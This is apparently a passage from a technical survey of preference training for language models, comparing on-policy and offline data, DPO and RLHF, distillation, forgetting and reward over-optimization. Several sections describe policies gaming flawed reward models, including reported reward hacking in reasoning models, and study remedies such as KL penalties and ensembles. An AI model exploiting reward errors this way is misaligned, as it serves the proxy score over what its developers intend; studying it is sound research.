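| Response | Current probability | Target | Reverse step | Forward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fairly common | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
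| Good, rare | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.50 |

The reverse step favours good responses the policy already produces often over those it rarely produces, and the forward step does the opposite. Reverse methods are *mode-seeking*, meaning they quickly concentrate on some of the good responses. Both kinds of method reach the same target if training continues long enough, but developers usually stop earlier, when a policy concentrated on one kind of good response scores better than one still spreading its probability over all of them.

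A negative gradient has a similar effect even on fixed data. If an update halves the probability of a response from 0.2 to 0.1 and changes no other score, the probability of every other response grows by an eighth. A response with a probability of 0.6 gains 0.075, while one with 0.01 gains only about 0.001. Most of the freed probability goes to the response that was already most likely. This helps if that response is good, but otherwise it makes a bad response more likely. The argument assumes a separate score for each response, and Tajwar and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees for real models.

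In 2024 researchers also argued over whether PPO or DPO was better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, compared the two and focused on improving how developers implement PPO. Tang and colleagues count it among the studies that found on-policy sampling important. Such comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because PPO and DPO differ in their loss and their use of a reward model as well as in the source of their responses. When Tajwar and colleagues gave DPO fresh samples, it outperformed PPO on their length tasks, although they warn that this may not hold in general.

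### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments usually keep DPO's loss and change where the response pairs come from. *DCRM* (2025) describes how fixed data sets already differ in this respect. The original DPO work proposed sampling both responses from the reference model, but many popular data sets pair responses from two different people or models. Some label the stronger model's response as preferred without judging the responses individually.

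Sun and colleagues compared DPO on existing pairs from UltraFeedback with DPO on pairs generated by the model being trained. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. The scores are length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

| Pairs in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
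|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing (one round only) | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own (one round only) | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, existing | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own responses in every case. Zephyr did best when trained on existing pairs first and its own responses afterwards. Two rounds on its own responses left it 14 points lower. Phi-2 did slightly better with existing pairs throughout, but the differences were so small that they may be noise.

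Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model benefits from varied responses in the first stage and from high-quality responses close to its own in the second. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had extensive instruction-following training, while the Zephyr model had only had supervised fine-tuning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when good responses were rare. How often the samples were renewed may explain the difference. With frequent sampling, a small improvement in one batch makes better responses more common in the next. A weak model trained on only one or two large batches of its own responses sees few good ones, and existing data can supply more. Zephyr's results support training on existing data first and the model's own responses second, although the evidence comes from one model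 and one labeller.

Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on its own responses and then on those of aya-3B, a smaller model. For each of 20,000 prompts, a model wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. For the dispreferred one, they used the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score, which avoids the very worst outputs. The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on reading, knowledge and language tests after DPO in one language or in all seven together.

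| Language | Own pairs, one language | aya-3B's pairs, one language | Own pairs, seven languages | aya-3B's pairs, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
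| Average | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The model's own pairs gave better results in 10 of the 14 comparisons, but the advantage is small. In the single-language runs, the advantage depends on Italian, where most of the gain comes from one knowledge test. Without Italian, both averages are +0.2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not. But the experiment cannot separate source from quality, because aya-3B is also the weaker model and its responses had lower reward scores. Its responses were also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B, so its 64 responses to a prompt were probably more alike and offered less contrast. Pairs from a stronger outside model, sampled at the same temperature, would be a better test. The training method mattered more than the source. Imitating aya-3B's best responses lowered EuroLLM-9B's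 scores in every language, by between 2.5 and 10.3 points, whereas DPO on aya-3B's pairs never lowered them by more than 0.7.

Continuous online training needs a judge throughout, which is expensive if the judge is a person or a large model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of the model's own responses before training and mix it with existing pairs. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such a batch should capture part of the benefit of online training, because it is on-policy at the start.

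One small comparison favoured a single batch over continuous sampling. On Danish tests, EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points from DPO on a fixed batch of its own responses, but stayed within 0.2 points of its original score with online DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method, which sampled only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. Both versions used EuroLLM-9B's own responses, so the comparison tests how often to renew them and doesn't support training on another model's responses.

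## Why training on a model's own responses can help

Tang and colleagues found that policies trained online wrote better answers than policies trained offline, even though both learned from the same comparisons. This is puzzling because, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none.

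The same work proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning produces the same policy as DPO. The conditions are that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions, the model can represent the best policies, and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model then fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only converts it into the policy that DPO learns directly. This holds regardless of which responses the data contain.

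In practice, training on a model's own responses helps. In the experiment below, Pythia models learned to summarize posts, all with the same DPO loss and settings. The figures are the percentage of the models' summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
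| The same, for two passes | 52.2 | not tested |
| DPO on the fine-tuned model's own responses, labelled by a reward model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the human comparisons, then on that model's own responses | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The reward model learned from the same human comparisons and started from the same fine-tuned model. The runs in the second and fourth rows took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. However, each new pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 responses, so the contrast was probably clearer than in the human pairs.

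### Responses missing from the data

Training on a model's own new responses may help because they add information from the reference model. The KL penalty on a new response depends only on its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so the response doesn't need a label. DPO's loss uses these probabilities only for responses in its training data.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem about two coverage conditions, for data sampled from the reference model. *Global coverage* requires a number $C$ such that, for every possible policy and every response,

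$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

*Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Global coverage is very demanding because it has to hold even for a policy that always writes the same response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $C$ would have to be at least about $10^{470}$.

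Suppose there are three possible responses, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model produces the third only once in a million draws. A data set of 10,000 pairs will almost certainly not contain it.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | Best policy | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.073 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| Third | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.9 |

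Both policies make the first response 2.7 times as likely as the second, and the DPO loss here depends only on that ratio. But the KL penalty is 0.11 for the best policy and 12.1 for the other. A method that samples from the other policy would draw the third response nine times in ten, so the penalty would affect training immediately. If the reference model never produced the third response, the penalty would be infinite. Song and colleagues use such a case to prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage.

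For reinforcement learning with a reward model, local coverage is enough if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy's divergence from the reference model is then at most $2R/\beta$, so only policies within that distance need to be covered.

The theorem depends on the limit on the scores. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the third response a score of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy for these scores still produces that response only about once in 90,000 draws. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces that response 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on fresh samples enforces the penalty, but a small penalty can't outweigh a large error in the reward model. The theorem does not contradict the equivalence proof, which assumes that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same functions. Here they can't, because only the reward model's scores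 are bounded.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that DPO will find such a policy. The probabilities of a model's responses depend on shared parameters, so training on comparisons can also change the probabilities of responses that aren't in the data. Song and colleagues prove that this can let DPO correctly raise the probability of the best response even when the data doesn't include it.

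Their algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), tests the explanation more directly. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. The first two rows show results on summaries. The last shows results on general chat, using the length-adjusted win rate from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
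|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.4 | 30.7 | not reported | not reported |

Unlabelled samples therefore provide some of the benefit of online training. HyPO's win rate on summaries is still lower than PPO's, which suggests that the reward model's labels on new responses also help.

### Errors that compound

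A model trained on other people's text learns what to write after their prefixes. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a prefix unlike any in its training data. Suppose it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token while it is on familiar ground, and in the worst case gets every token wrong after its first error. The expected number of wrong tokens in a response of length $T$ is

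$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \le \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

so the bound grows with the square of the length. If training instead keeps the error rate at $\varepsilon$ on the prefixes that the model itself produces, the expected number is only $\varepsilon T$. The table assumes one error per thousand tokens.

| Response length | Wrong tokens, trained on others' prefixes (worst case) | Wrong tokens, trained on its own prefixes |
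|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

This is the standard argument for letting a learner practise, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* traces to work by Ross and colleagues in 2011. The paper also questions whether the argument applies to language models, because a model that can't delete tokens may be unable to recover from a mistake. But the models that Ko and colleagues studied sometimes recovered from cliff tokens, so it is too pessimistic to assume that a model never recovers.

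*On-policy distillation* trains a student model on responses it writes itself. A stronger teacher model computes next-token probabilities after each prefix of a response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the student instead learns from text that the teacher wrote.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied only which model wrote the training text for distillation. Training on the student's own text consistently helped on harder versions of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy on the original task depended more on whether training minimized the forward or the reverse KL divergence than on which model wrote the text. This fits the compounding-error argument if harder puzzles lead the student into unfamiliar prefixes more often, but the comparison didn't test whether they do.

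Training on a model's own responses can work less well when those responses are very long. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that on-policy distillation improved as they raised the maximum response length from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. To find out why, they had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a long prefix may already contain a fatal error. But the teacher was much more confident after its own prefixes, so the drop also came from the student's text being unfamiliar to it.

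Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2.57 points, and its score on one competition at 39,000 tokens by 4.92 points.

In distillation, a model can learn from its own responses because the teacher provides new information about every prefix. In preference training with a fixed set of comparisons, training on the model's own responses helps only if the reward model can detect the model's new mistakes.

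### Judging may be easier than writing

A reader can often tell that a summary omits the main point without being able to write a good summary. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty between judging an answer and writing one a *generation-verification gap*. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers six explanations for the advantage of online training, which uses the model's own responses, and finds most support for one based on this gap.

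The argument has three premises. On many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximizes it. Neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. And reinforcement learning returns only policies that are optimal for the reward model it is given. If all three hold, online training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies the model can express. The preference for simple rewards helps the learner make better use of the comparisons without adding any information to them.

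Several results support the first premise for summaries. When researchers sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest score, a reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of equal size. Using a larger reward model did not improve the results further, but using a larger policy did. Separate reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, both on data similar to the training set and on unfamiliar data.

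If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments with Pythia 1.4B tested this. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which made writing about as easy as judging. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary appears in the same order in the response. To predict this score, a reward model would need to have learned the reference summary, and a model that had learned it could write it out.

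| Task and measure | DPO | DPO, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage did almost disappear, but other explanations predict the same results. Two-word summaries leave little room for errors to compound, and the data has far fewer possible summaries to cover. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the reference summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Simple rewards alone also don't easily explain why shuffling the online data removed most of the benefit in Tang and colleagues' main experiment, since shuffling didn't change the labels.

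### When the models cannot fit the truth

RLHF and DPO can stop being equivalent if the reward model or the policy is too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze the case of unlimited data and exact optimization. They use "RLHF" only for training with a separate reward model.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Result |
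|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are both optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

If neither the reward model nor the policy can fit the true reward, but both can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both in this case because it concentrates the policy's limited capacity on responses the policy generates. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO may fail to close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampler designed to close it.

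The second row resembles the generation-verification gap, and the formula for token values shows why it may be common. A simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model has to score only the finished response, but a DPO policy has to express the value of every prefix, which also depends on how the reference model tends to continue from there.

Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO can need more data even if both models can fit the truth. In a task with two-token responses, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Ignoring constants, the squared error after $n$ comparisons shrinks like $k\log d/n$ for a reward model that exploits this, and like $d/n$ for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons. But achieving the reward model's rate requires searching over sets of features, which becomes impractical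 when there are many features. A practical method guarantees only an error proportional to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's.

Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agree with the theory. RLHF outperformed online DPO when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and did not restrict the policy. Separate reward models also outperformed implicit rewards with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, especially at the lower end of that range. Because the models are small and the restrictions artificial, the experiments confirm the direction of the effects but not which case describes current training.

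### Each batch can improve the next

If a judge can label new responses throughout, online training has the further advantage of comparing good answers with each other more often as the model improves. Suppose the reference model gives each of two good answers a probability of 1 per cent. Only 2 pairs in 10,000 will contain both. If the first update raises both probabilities to 20 per cent, 800 pairs in 10,000 will contain both, and the next batch will show much more clearly which answer is better.

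Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, online DPO collects more informative data as the policy improves. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features of responses vary under the sampling policy and under the best policy. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the best one, in a region where every policy has better coverage. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

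Let $C$ be the worst coverage at the starting distance $R$, and $\epsilon$ the error the developer will accept. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs required are

$$\text{offline:}\quad \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{online:}\quad \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

In the worst case, $C$ is about $e^R$. With $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 2.2 million pairs and online training about 100,000. Both need roughly $C$ pairs, here 22,000, before they can learn much. Good responses that the starting model rarely writes are still hard to find with online sampling, but it has to find them far fewer times.

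The theorem assumes that the judge follows the true preferences in every round, so it doesn't solve the puzzle of fixed human data. If the judge is a flawed reward model, the policy converges to that model's preferences. The guarantee also assumes a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough, whatever the initial coverage, if half of each batch comes from a set of responses chosen in advance for their variety, so purely on-policy data are not essential.

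In one chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0 per cent before training. Three passes over a fixed set of preference pairs raised it to 41.3 per cent. Training on fresh pairs in each of three rounds raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 per cent. The first round did no better than the fixed pairs, and the advantage appeared only once the updated policy supplied the data. The run with fresh pairs also received new labels in every round, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better coverage from that of more feedback.

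### Forgetting less

Training on its own responses may also help a model keep skills that the new training does not cover. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which had a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained with GRPO scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored substantially worse. The same happened with a robot-control model.

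Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training helps because it picks a solution close to the original model. Suppose a task accepts any even digit as the label for a picture of a 4, and the model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers and rescaling gives 0.86 for "4" and 0.14 for "8", a divergence of 0.36 from the original model. Training on examples that always use "8" would make the model just as accurate, but with a divergence of 2.30. They prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and a suitably simple family of policies, policy gradients converge to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

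In a small image experiment of this kind, divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. For language models, the figure was 71 per cent. To find the cause of the smaller divergence, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Source of responses | Lowers the probability of wrong answers? | Forgetting |
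|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Less |
| Imitating the policy's own correct answers | Current policy | No | Less |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside | No | More |
| SimPO, a contrastive method | Outside | Yes | More |

Training can also get this benefit without fresh sampling. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate the outputs of one that had already gone through reinforcement learning did about as well as the reinforcement learning itself. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the training data moved the model from its starting point.

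Several later studies agree. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to on-policy data, rather than to the KL penalty or the advantage calculation, and finds that sampling only at the start of each pass also helps. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learning a series of tasks forgot little with reinforcement learning but a great deal with supervised fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost a negligible amount of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps supervised fine-tuning but makes the data more on-policy.

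Results for distillation are less consistent. When only the source of the text changed, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that the learning rate determined how much the student forgot. This may be because both students had to match the same teacher, whereas reinforcement learning can reach the nearest of many correct solutions. But *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which on-policy distillation kept 95 per cent of earlier performance and supervised fine-tuning kept 83 per cent. Both had moved equally far by one measure of their outputs, so distance alone did not explain the forgetting.

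Training on a model's own responses can also fail to protect a rare skill. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simplified model with one old and one new kind of behaviour. Supervised training on new examples alone eliminates the old behaviour, while mixing in old examples preserves it in proportion to their share. On-policy training with a target that includes the old behaviour also preserves it, but only if the old behaviour still appears in the samples. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of showing the old behaviour, a batch of 64 has a 53 per cent chance of containing no examples of it.

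### Experiments that would separate the explanations

These explanations are largely compatible, since better coverage, practice on the model's own prefixes and a simple reward model could all contribute to the same result. Coverage improvement applies when a judge supplies new labels, and reduced forgetting concerns skills outside the comparisons. It is not yet known how much each of the other three contributes when the human data are fixed.

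An experiment to answer this question would give every run the same human comparisons, starting model and number of training pairs. It would also match the contrast within pairs across runs, which the Pythia experiment did not do. Each of the following changes would then test some explanations more directly than others.

| Change | If coverage matters most | If compounding errors matter most | If simple rewards matter most |
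|---|---|---|---|
| Use fresh responses only for the KL penalty, as in HyPO | Most of the gain remains | Little gain remains | Little gain remains |
| Label fresh responses with DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model | Some gain remains | Some gain remains if the labels catch new mistakes | The gain disappears |
| Have the reward model label one large batch from the reference model | The gain shrinks as the policy moves away | The gain shrinks as the policy moves away | Most of the gain remains |
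| Lengthen responses while keeping both the reward and the best policy simple | The gap grows if the data miss more responses | The gap grows with length | There is little gap at any length |

The last test could use responses of 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens and reward the share of sentences that obey one easily learned rule. To compare coverage and compounding errors, researchers could have the reference model complete prefixes written by the current policy. If errors on unfamiliar prefixes are the main problem, training on these responses should recover much of the benefit of online training, even though the reference model wrote the endings.

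## Whether the reward model can judge new kinds of response

On-policy training keeps the policy's data up to date, but not the reward model's. The reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of responses written before the policy's training begins, then scores whatever the policy writes. As the policy changes, its responses look less and less like the ones in those comparisons. The update uses a new kind of response like any other, but its score may be wrong. Importance ratios for the policy can't correct this, because the error is in the reward.

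More comparisons between the reference model's responses may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits preferences between the reference model's responses is generally not the one that best fits preferences between the current policy's. For example, suppose judges prefer longer answers up to 300 words and dislike anything longer, but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and score. If it is trained on answers of 50 to 200 words, it will score a 1,000-word answer above any shorter one.

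### Why overrated responses win

A reward model can mislead the policy even if its errors are as often too low as too high. Suppose every response has a true quality of 1. The reward model scores familiar responses at 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, and new kinds of response at 0 or 2 with equal chance. With one candidate of each kind, the new one scores higher half the time. With four of each, a new one scores highest unless all four new ones score 0, which happens one time in sixteen.

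The last column shows the same example, except that new responses are worth only 0.8 and score −0.2 or 1.8. They get the highest score just as often, but choosing the highest-scoring response now lowers quality.

| Candidates of each kind | New kind chosen | Average winning score | True quality if new responses are worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.94 | 0.81 |
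| 8 | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Many policy-gradient updates against the same reward model have an effect similar to picking the highest-scoring response, although a single update doesn't do this. The reward model repeats its error each time it scores a given response, so the errors don't average out. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy shows how strong the effect can be. If all responses are worth 1 and the reference model produces both kinds equally often, the best policy for these scores produces the new kind 53 per cent of the time with $\beta = 2$, 79 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.99 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$.

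### The over-optimization curve

*Reward over-optimization* occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work builds on their measurement. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

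They used PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad \text{PPO}:\; R = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model and the method ($\beta'$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$). The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta'$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance.

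Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. They show that if quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected quality. Such errors can therefore slow the rise in quality but cannot cause the fall.

The PPO curve also describes methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve fitted the win rates of DPO-type methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Tang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in both online and offline runs.

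The role of the amount of preference data became clearer in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve average quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

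where $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The intuition is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many random draws improves very slowly as the number grows. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for one in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is much stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

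The remedies for over-optimization act on different parts of the process.

| Remedy | What it changes | New human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far the policy moves | No |
| Ensemble | The scores of responses on which reward models disagree | No |
| Repeated label collection | The comparisons the reward model learns from | Yes |
| Reweighting | The influence of each old comparison | No |
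| Self-supervised updates | The reward model, using its own scores for new responses | No |

### Staying close to the reference model

A KL penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and it discourages good new responses as well as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

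Aouad and colleagues suggest a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, which is 12.6 for $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 1$. Going higher risks over-optimization, while a smaller divergence wastes some of the data. The number doesn't apply directly to PPO, because they tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training. PPO diverges far more for the same improvement, since many of its changes to the policy have little to do with the reward.

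Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the strength of the penalty improved PPO's summaries, but less than their own method did. They also tried changing the penalty partway through training to measure divergence from the current policy instead of the original one, keeping the same reward model. This raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, to 67.5 per cent, from 59.6 per cent for ordinary PPO. These are single runs, but they suggest that the original penalty had restricted the policy where the reward model was still useful.

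A strong penalty in one stage of training may also cause problems in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, more conservative offline training made reward hacking worse during later online training. The reward hacking came from responses unlike those the reward models were trained on, the kind that staying close to the reference model should prevent.

### Lowering the score where reward models disagree

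An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Their scores tend to agree on familiar responses and spread out on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread can signal that a response is unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the general approach for best-of-n, which is to subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. This works if the uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones.

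Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several ensemble rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for a response, such as the members' scores, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. It resembles the formula for the value of a prefix with the signs reversed, so the lowest scores count most instead of the highest. When $\beta$ is large, the result approaches the mean score. When $\beta$ is small, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

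Suppose three reward models give a familiar response 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and a new one 2.5, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Rule | Familiar response | New response | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | New |
| Formula with $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.79 | Familiar |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.71 | Familiar |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.10 | Familiar |

All three cautious rules discourage the new response even if it is excellent. A developer could instead use the disagreement to decide which responses to send to a judge. No rule helps when the members agree on a wrong score. For example, if long answers won most of the comparisons, every member may learn to overrate length, and their scores will differ little.

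*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where ensemble members disagree or human labels vary. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but this result comes from small grid worlds, where unfamiliar situations are much easier to recognize than in text.

The result for language models is weaker. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) combined reward models from successive rounds of training. When the reward models had 70 million parameters each, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. When they had 160 million, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one did much better.

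An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, because every member has to process every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less computation, in which the members share most of their network or developers average several models' parameters into one. Members that share more of their network may also share more of their errors.

### Collecting new labels on current responses

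New human comparisons correct errors in the reward model that cannot be found from the existing data. In each round, people compare responses from the latest policy, the reward model learns from the results, and the policy trains against the new reward model.

Gao and colleagues predicted that this would raise the final gold score by $\beta' d\log k$ if their PPO curve applies in every round and each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta' d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,\beta' d$.

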